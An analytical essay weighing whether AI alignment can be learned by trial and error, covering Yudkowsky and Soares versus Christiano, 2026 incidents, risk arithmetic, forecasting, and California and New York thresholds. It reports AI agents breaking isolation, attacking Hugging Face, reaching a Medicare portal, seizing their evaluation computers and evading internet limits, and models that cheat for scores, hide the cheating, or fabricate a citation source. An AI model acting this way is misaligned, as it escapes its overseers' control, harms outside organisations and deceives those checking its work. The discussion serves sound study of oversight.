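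Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over, then train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is not the AI that matters. An AI that has built a real weapon or escape route understands it in detail, and won't be in the same state of mind as an AI that was told about a fake one. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But they would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they couldn't have tested that theory on an AI that was able to take over. Having several superintelligences police each other has the same problem, because it would also have to work the first time.

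Their other comparison is with Newton's mechanics. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Newton's theory had passed an enormous number of tests, but scientists relying on it would have failed because it breaks down near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

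Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that succeeding on the first attempt is impossible. Engineers who build space probes sometimes manage it, but they understand the relevant physics far better than AI researchers understand their systems. It is hard to deny that there would be a first attempt that counted if AI ever became that powerful. The chance of failure depends on how much people can learn beforehand.

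### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, thinks developers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that they have to get alignment right on that try, but complains that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand.

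Christiano expects the dangerous systems to have close predecessors. Before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machines, someone will have one that can do something slightly less impressive. Training favours systems that do impressive things, so it would tend to weed out any that tried to hide their abilities until they were strong enough to strike. Developers can also keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable, rather than aligning a weak system and hoping the result survives a leap to high intelligence.

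Christiano makes a similar argument about deception. Yudkowsky worries that a deceptive AI would hide other alignment problems from researchers until it was too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, and that if they don't solve it, humanity loses regardless of the other problems.

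This is a good reply to the idea that research on weak systems is useless, but Christiano is much less optimistic that companies will do the research. He thinks they will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

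Some researchers had become fairly relaxed about alignment by early 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers had also begun to create deliberately misaligned AI models, called "model organisms", to test possible remedies.

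Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that companies can improve their safeguards step by step. But he said they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and would probably trust his favourite one's considered values over an average person's, but he remains very worried about future models.

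The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks alignment will work like aviation safety. Engineers dealt with the causes of aircraft crashes one at a time, without a grand theory of why crashes happen. When they found metal fatigue, for example, they required inspections. They also added backup systems and watched for early signs of trouble. Decker doubts that a pause to research alignment would achieve much, because researchers need to work with the systems they hope to make safe.

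Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies by imagining that Decker is a slave of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon learns to do neither. The demons then decide to make millions of copies of him and his friends, enough to outnumber the demons a thousand to one, and to give the humans superhuman strength. One demon tells Decker it isn't worried about a revolt. The demons have corrected every problem they have seen, but Decker behaves well only because he can't win.

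The story assumes that an AI behaves well to avoid punishment. This may not be true, since training might give it good motives. But the comparison with aviation makes AI mistakes look too easy to correct, because an AI with bad motives might hide them until no one is checking, which an aircraft with a weak wing can't do.

### How much the speed of progress matters

In another supplement to the book, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. They guess that AI will improve suddenly at certain points, but the AI in the book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human level. They argue that researchers with plenty of time could learn a lot about weak systems, but these would still differ in many important ways from the first system powerful enough to be a point of no return. An AI that behaves well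 95% of the time might still be disastrous once it is that powerful.

Critics have objected that *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, relies on very fast progress. The essay claimed that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any human. Critics pointed out that this was not true of chess, essay writing or programming, and a defender conceded that the wording was exaggerated.

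The exaggeration matters because AI of roughly human ability might exist for several years before AI far beyond it. During that time, people would know what was coming and could use the human-level systems for safety research. One critic guessed that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The critic also thought an argument for doom should at least mention such a period, even if the people making it expected the period to change nothing.

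A defender replied by comparing AI to a baby dragon growing up in a city. People can gain years of experience with the dragon while it is small, but they still have to predict correctly how it will behave once it can defeat the army. The defender said this is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and whether the city has one dragon or a hundred. The critic answered that a difference in conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The difference has to matter, as it would if an AI worked against its overseers and hid the evidence.

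The defender then supposed that 24 things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. People notice early signs of 12 and foresee another six, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. If each of those six independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, humanity has about a 53% chance of avoiding one. That rises to about 94% if the chance is 1% each. Nobody knows how many such surprises there will be or how dangerous they are, so people with the same evidence can reach very different estimates of the risk.

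Slow progress could reduce the number of surprises. Suppose it takes six months to find a flaw, understand it and build a remedy. The remedy would be ready for the next generation of AI if developers release one a year, but three more generations would appear first if they release one every two months. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that fast progress could also cause several safeguards to fail at once. That would make it harder to work out what had gone wrong. His argument can hold even if progress is slow, but humanity's chances would still be better.

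AI progress has been gradual so far, but it may not stay that way. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicts that AI will improve steadily until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions the book doesn't settle, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

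Forecasters disagree about when such a jump might come. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion in AI capability before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for society to need a proper plan, but disagreed about how much the fairly good behaviour of current AI reveals about systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people, the question Yudkowsky and Soares raise about Bob.

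### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, has become much more alarmed about the near future. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within that year was closer to 10% than 1%.

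He still thinks developers can learn from experience, but is now more doubtful that they will learn fast enough. He suspects that their methods of assessing risk aren't mature enough for them to notice when things are starting to go wrong. He also says no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving, which he describes as building the plane while flying it.

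Some attempts to correct AI may make its mistakes harder to see. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If developers then see fewer cases, they can't tell whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

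Christiano also worries that companies will be unable to stop when they need to. If a company builds a dangerous system and delays releasing it, someone may steal it and continue with less care. He therefore wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Trial and error with AI thus requires protection against theft. The aviation comparison leaves out this condition, since an airline can ground its planes after a crash without worrying that a rival will steal and fly them.

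### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on how quickly companies notice that their AI has done something it shouldn't.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

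In June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during safety evaluations that it had set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency, the evaluations dated back to April, and software from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems.

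| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and at least a month to learn about the Medicare access. The delay in Anthropic's case was at most about four months, though the company may have known for some time before it told the public.

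These figures probably overstate how well detection works, because they include only incidents that someone eventually found. The trouble at OpenAI may also have started well before July. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May and that the first large waves of unauthorised online activity came in June. They add that OpenAI wasn't reasonably open about what had happened until the end of July, and that reports in August showed the trouble had been much worse than the company's first statements implied.

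### Pauses and new releases

Both companies then paused some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations, and for several weeks it paused its riskier training environments.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI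 said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The delay in releasing new models was short. By mid-November, according to Zvi, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and let outside evaluators work inside the company, though he calls them only "somewhat embedded". The release doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem with GPT-6.1, since a company could release a successor because it was safer or because waiting had become too expensive.

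Zvi also describes another rise in cyber incidents that week. Most came with assurances that the cause wasn't an attack but AI overloading a system or an urgent security update crashing it. He is openly sarcastic about these explanations. They may all be true, but an attack would be easier to miss among so many accidental failures.

### How each side reads them

People who trust trial and error can find much support in these incidents. The agents caused real harm, but they were far from superintelligent, and the companies contained them. OpenAI also seems to have reacted faster as it gained experience. In July it took nine days to identify its agents, but in September it stopped the affected training run and announced a much wider pause within five days. It found the problem with GPT-6.1 before the public could use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that better external limits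 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

*What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares the most alarming incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. Such tests would destroy a lot of dummies without showing that cars are inherently unsafe. Hanania also points out that new technologies usually reveal their dangers early. The comparison fits tests that stay inside the laboratory, but some incidents affected real organisations, namely Hugging Face and the three that Anthropic's models breached.

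Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. By the end, the agents had taken control of the computers running their evaluation. He says they mainly lacked the tendency to treat people as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises Christiano's warning that if a far more capable model, such as a future GPT-10, did something similar, humanity might find it hard to recover.

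Zvi suspects that many people would reject this step, and he suggests several ways such an incident could end less badly. The AI might get the score it was pursuing and stop seeking more control, or decide the risk wasn't worth it. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage. But someone who relies on the last possibility has to explain why people would notice a stronger system sooner than OpenAI noticed the agents in the Medicare portal.

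Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes many AI safety researchers as wanting to prepare now and decide what to do once dangerous AI is close enough to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect warnings clear enough for this plan. The 2026 incidents were clear enough warnings that a leading company stopped training, but it still released a more advanced model by November. This response was stronger than a complete pessimist would expect but much weaker than the researchers' plan requires.

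### What would favour one reading

Correction works only while

time to notice + time to respond < time the AI needs to do something irreversible

A more capable AI will probably need less time, so companies have to get faster to keep the same margin. They could measure part of this by staging harmless breaches without telling the staff who monitor their agents, and timing how long the staff take to find each one. The optimists' case would be much stronger if detection time fell faster than the agents' working time over several generations of AI, and weaker if outsiders kept discovering breaches before the developers did.

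Another test is whether remedies still work on systems built after them. Developers could write down how well they expect one generation's safeguards to work on the next, then apply them unchanged. Christiano's 2022 view would gain support if the predictions were usually right and most new failures resembled ones already seen in weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if serious failures kept appearing with no earlier sign, even though researchers had looked hard for one. It would gain even more if a model behaved well whenever it recognised that it was being tested, but misbehaved when it seemed to have a real opportunity.

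Success in these tests would be weaker evidence than failure, because every test would happen while people could still survive a mistake. Safeguards that worked on ten generations of AI systems would be encouraging, but the eleventh system might be the first with a real chance of taking over. If the safeguards failed on several of the first ten, there would be little reason to expect them to work on the eleventh.

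## How probable and how large a disaster must be to make alignment a priority

Testing a safeguard on an AI that could take over risks a takeover. Governments, companies and donors therefore have to decide how much alignment work to pay for while still unsure how dangerous AI will become. One way to decide is to estimate how much harm the work would prevent on average.

### Turning beliefs about impact into a number

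A simple version of the calculation is

expected lives saved = *P* × *M* × *L* × *r*

where *P* is the chance that AI passes the impact threshold, *M* is the chance that it is then misaligned and causes a disaster, *L* is the number of lives lost in that disaster, and *r* is the share of the risk that the work removes.

Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is 10%, *L* is 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) and *r* is one in a thousand. A sceptic who gives AI a 2% chance of passing the threshold gets 16,000 expected lives, while someone who gives it a 60% chance gets 480,000.

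Narayanan and Kapoor would want the formula to also include the chance that external limits on the AI fail. If those limits prevented nine out of ten disasters, the sceptic's figure would fall to 1,600 people, still about the population of a large village, and the other figure would fall to 48,000.

But alignment is a priority only if it deserves resources more than the alternatives do. Suppose the work costs $1 billion. With the original figures, that is $62,500 for each life saved by the sceptic's estimate and about $2,100 by the believer's. If another cause could save lives for $5,000 each, the sceptic should fund that cause and the believer should fund alignment. The two causes would be equally cost-effective at a 25% chance of passing the threshold.

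This break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the work removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a thousandth, a 2.5% chance of AI passing the threshold would be enough. If the chance of misalignment were 1% instead of 10%, the other cause would still take priority even if AI were certain to pass the threshold. People who agree about AI's impact can therefore disagree about whether to work on its goals.

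AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* points out that the priority of alignment also depends on when the problem will arise and what other problems people have.

The size of the loss matters too. Someone who counts people not yet born might add a thousand future lives for every present one, which would bring the sceptic's cost down to about $63 a life. If *L* is large enough, almost any probability makes alignment the top priority, so the argument then depends on whether anyone can trust very small probabilities.

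### Multiplying numbers that nobody knows

The example treats each probability as known. Suppose instead that three things have to go wrong for a disaster to happen, and nobody can tell whether the chance of each is 10% or 90%. Treating each chance as 50% gives a 12.5% risk of disaster. But there are eight equally likely combinations of these chances, and only one gives a high risk, about 73%. Three give about 8%, and the other four give less than 1%.

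In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applies this reasoning to forecasts of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, but he considers averages misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

The average is the right figure for someone who must choose now and can't find out more, because the one bad combination in the example accounts for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths. But it can mislead people about which kind of world they probably live in. If people can find out more, the wide spread is a reason to do so before spending heavily, since research that showed which combination was true might save a lot of money or many lives.

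### The case against using these probabilities in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't rely on figures like these at all. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence rather than start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI, because a number looks like the result of a method.

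Most good risk estimates come from records of similar events. An insurer can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate of their risk might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it includes. For AI, forecasters have looked to events such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't tell from any of these whether they will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

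A reliable theory can make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though this has never happened, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

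Forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for events that are far less likely. The second forecaster does worse only on the 1% of events where this floor applies, and only slightly on each.

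If the floor is *ε*, the forecasters' average scores differ by roughly *ε*² under the logarithmic rule, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Luck changes the average score over *N* forecasts by about √(0.1/*N*). This falls well below *ε*² only when *N* is around 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million forecasts for a floor of 1%. With the Brier score, the number is about 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

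This shows that overall scores are a poor way to catch the fault. A better way is to look only at the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 300 such forecasts were accurate, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the events happened. If each event really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. A few hundred forecasts could therefore expose a forecaster who seriously exaggerates small probabilities. They still wouldn't show that someone good at judging rare floods or bankruptcies is good at judging extinction from AI.

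### From forecasts to drastic policies

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their estimates won't remove a bias that most of these researchers and forecasters share.

The scoring rules may add to the problem. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values should report one near the top, because the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which can be much higher than the middle value. But a government calculating expected loss needs the average, so this particular effect isn't an error.

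Policymakers can misinterpret even a sound probability estimate. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

They worry most about governments taking the arithmetic literally. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. They compare the extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. They object to the wager's use of an unlimited loss, and to basing world-changing decisions on estimates made without a method.

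Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think a government that stops a company from releasing a model has to justify the decision to the people who lose by it, and that it shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would choose policies that are useful across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

### How good are the replies?

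Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that putting probabilities on long-term, rare or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman discloses working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. One benefit Hickman claims is accountability, because people can check who has repeatedly been right about AI progress. They can't check someone who says only that AI "could be dangerous", because no outcome would prove that wrong.

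Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for predictions about the next few years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting milestones such as economic effects, as long as the outcome is clear. Scoring works less well for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if they came true.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a stronger objection. If the risk is so uncertain, the reader argues, they can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader agrees that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asks why policies shouldn't also have to do enough good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

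That answer somewhat weakens the case for banning AI models, but it barely weakens the case for funding alignment research, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A charity choosing between causes can therefore accept nearly everything in their essay and still use forecasts in its calculations. Alignment research might even pass their test for policies, since a system that does what its users want is more useful whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's survival.

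People also rarely need an exact probability. In the worked example, the decision changes at 25%, so someone who puts the probability between 40% and 90% doesn't need to narrow it further. Precision matters when someone's range includes the break-even point. That person is better off admitting that the calculation doesn't settle the decision than choosing a number that makes it look settled.

In another comment, a reader raises a difficulty with *r*, the share of the risk that the work removes. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no equally natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building products. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless here, but a funder only has to compare what would happen with and without its money. That comparison is still hard to make,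 and it means that *r* shouldn't include risk reduction from work that companies would have paid for anyway.

### Whether early work helps later systems

However likely or large the danger, alignment work is worthwhile only if it reduces that danger. A common objection is that methods developed for today's AI may not apply to the systems that pose the danger. If the sceptic's work had a one-in-four chance of applying to those systems, the 16,000 expected lives would fall to 4,000.

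The objection is strongest for someone who thinks dangerous AI is many decades away. Much of the detailed work done now could be obsolete by then, and later researchers would know better which problems were real. The objection is weaker for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, because the technology would have less time to change.

Waiting is also risky because some work can't be hurried. A researcher may need one experiment's results to design the next, and a new field needs time to train people. If a remedy takes ten years of successive steps and AI passes the threshold in eight, doubling the staff in the final year won't produce it in time. This is a reason to start early on work that is slow and doesn't depend much on the details of current systems. General mathematical results such as those of Marklund and colleagues are one example, though their practical use is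 uncertain.

Early alignment work could also do harm by creating the false sense of safety that Critch and Krueger warned about, or by making a more powerful system easier to sell. Warnings about powerful AI can attract people who want to build it. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. On average, it removes only a fifth of a thousandth, so the sceptic's expected benefit falls from 16,000 lives to 3,200. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero however large the disaster.

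A larger *L* doesn't help with this problem, because it increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Garfinkel's demand for leverage therefore applies to alignment work too.

### What one more researcher adds

Extra work usually becomes less valuable as a field grows, because the first researchers take the most promising problems. Suppose, again for illustration, that every doubling of the field removes 10% of the remaining risk. One more researcher in a field of *N* people then removes about 0.15/*N* of the remaining risk.

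The table keeps the other numbers from the worked example and assumes the same remaining risk at every field size.

| Researchers already in the field | Share of the risk that one more removes | Expected lives, 2% chance of passing the threshold | Expected lives, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15% | 24,000 | 730,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.015% | 2,400 | 73,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | 240 | 7,300 |

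A sceptic deciding whether to join a field of 100 people gets a higher figure than a believer deciding whether to join one of 10,000. Learning that the field had grown a hundredfold would therefore be a better reason to choose another career than becoming thirty times more sceptical about AI's impact.

Averaging the field's achievement over all its researchers hides this effect. On the same assumption, going from one researcher to 1,000 would remove about 65% of the original risk, an average of 0.065% per researcher. But the next researcher would remove only about 0.005% of the original risk, a twelfth of that average.

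Real fields don't follow such a smooth curve. A project that needs fifty specialists may achieve nothing with the first forty, so later people can be worth more than earlier ones. Researchers also differ greatly in ability. Still, the next person may not be as valuable as the average one so far, and alignment can remain important even if it needs fewer new people than before.

### The lines in California and New York

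Lawmakers have had to choose figures without settling any of this. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

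The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition but adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a market crash alone wouldn't reach the $1 billion threshold.

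The threshold of 50 people looks more like a political compromise than the result of a calculation. The findings at the start of SB 53 don't explain the choice. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that New York's original law set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, before an amendment in March 2026 copied California's threshold of 50. A California State Assembly committee also analysed what appears to be an earlier draft of the California bill that set the threshold at 100.

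Both laws set the threshold far below the end of human control, and a thousand times below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar disaster. But they would not cover some serious harm from misaligned goals. If the power-grid controller caused a blackout that killed 60 hospital patients, the incident wouldn't qualify, because the controller had obeyed its operators and committed no crime. The laws also exclude harm that builds up over many small incidents, which is most of what Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. fear.

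The laws also set a minimum size for a disaster but no minimum probability. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. A $1 billion loss would have an expected cost of $100 million in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Large developers must set and publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how they act on the resulting assessments.

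Passing a threshold mostly creates duties to assess, publish and report. New York's original law would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the amendment removed that ban and a requirement for independent audits. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's limit. Most of these duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

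In California and New York, the rule closest to alignment requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. The rule applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but nobody has to be hurt. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both if lives are in immediate danger. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

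The law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers use this measure of computing power as a rough guide to capability because a developer can calculate it in advance. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers, but this requirement doesn't extend to the 50-person threshold.

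Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government still had no equivalent law in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement aimed at overriding state AI laws, but none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would use the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force.

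### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes it as a process for tracking advanced capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security requirements.

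A capability level lets a company act before anyone is hurt. It doesn't measure a model's goals, since a model on either side of the Critical level could be perfectly obedient or badly misaligned. The attack on Hugging Face came from a different, unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework and adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

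OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, ties safeguards to a model's stage of development and use. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. Under this approach, alignment testing can begin before a model becomes dangerously capable.

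OpenAI also has a lower and less precise threshold for telling the public about misalignment. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI researchers report unintended behaviour to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies and regulators.

One of the incidents it disclosed in September 2026 was almost trivial and caused no harm by the standards of the state laws. During a test of how well a model could cite public data, the model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source.

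| Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss (California and New York) | Harm |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations (California, New York and the FRONTIER Act) | Computing power, as a guide to capability |
| Critical level for cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Capability |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls (California and New York) | Behaviour, together with the added risk of harm |
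| Unintended behaviour that senior staff decide to investigate (OpenAI) | Behaviour |

The behavioural thresholds give the most direct evidence about *M*, the chance of misalignment. They are also the easiest for a company to avoid crossing by not looking for incidents, because an incident counts only once somebody notices it. When OpenAI announced its disclosure policy, Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, said he didn't believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed.

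## What surveys show about expected impact and concern for alignment

Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how urgent alignment is. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about how capable it will become. Surveys partly support this claim, because people who expect more from AI tend to worry more about it. But forecasters who expect nearly the same abilities can still give estimates of the chance of disaster that differ more than a hundredfold.

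### What the claim predicts

Zvi sorts people by how many "pills" they have swallowed, meaning how many of three things about AI they take seriously. The first is what AI can already do, the second is that it will be able to do a lot more, and the third is that within our lifetimes it will do nearly everything better than people. Zvi takes all three seriously. He thinks stopping at the second is wrong but reasonable, and that stopping earlier is unreasonable.

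People who accept the second pill but not the third are often skeptical about superintelligence because they think that intelligence adds little beyond the human level, or that scarce chips and slow experiments will hold AI back. Zvi says even they should want radically more investment in alignment. In his view, the third pill matters mainly for measures with serious drawbacks, such as an international pause.

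The claim is hard to test as he words it. Anyone can dismiss a counterexample as insincere, and "future capabilities" might mean whether AI reaches human level, how far it goes beyond that, or how soon. The fairest test is whether people who expect similar capabilities worry equally.

Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute argues instead, in an essay quoted in *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026), that evidence can't settle arguments about futures nobody has seen. He thinks people therefore fall back on philosophy, political intuitions and sometimes tribal identity. They may disagree, for example, about whether intelligence leads to good values. If Chalmers is right, people who agreed about AI's capabilities would still disagree about its danger.

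### Forecasters who agree that powerful AI is coming

The Forecasting Research Institute, which held the 2022 tournament on existential risk, ran a project close to this test in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

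| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
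| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

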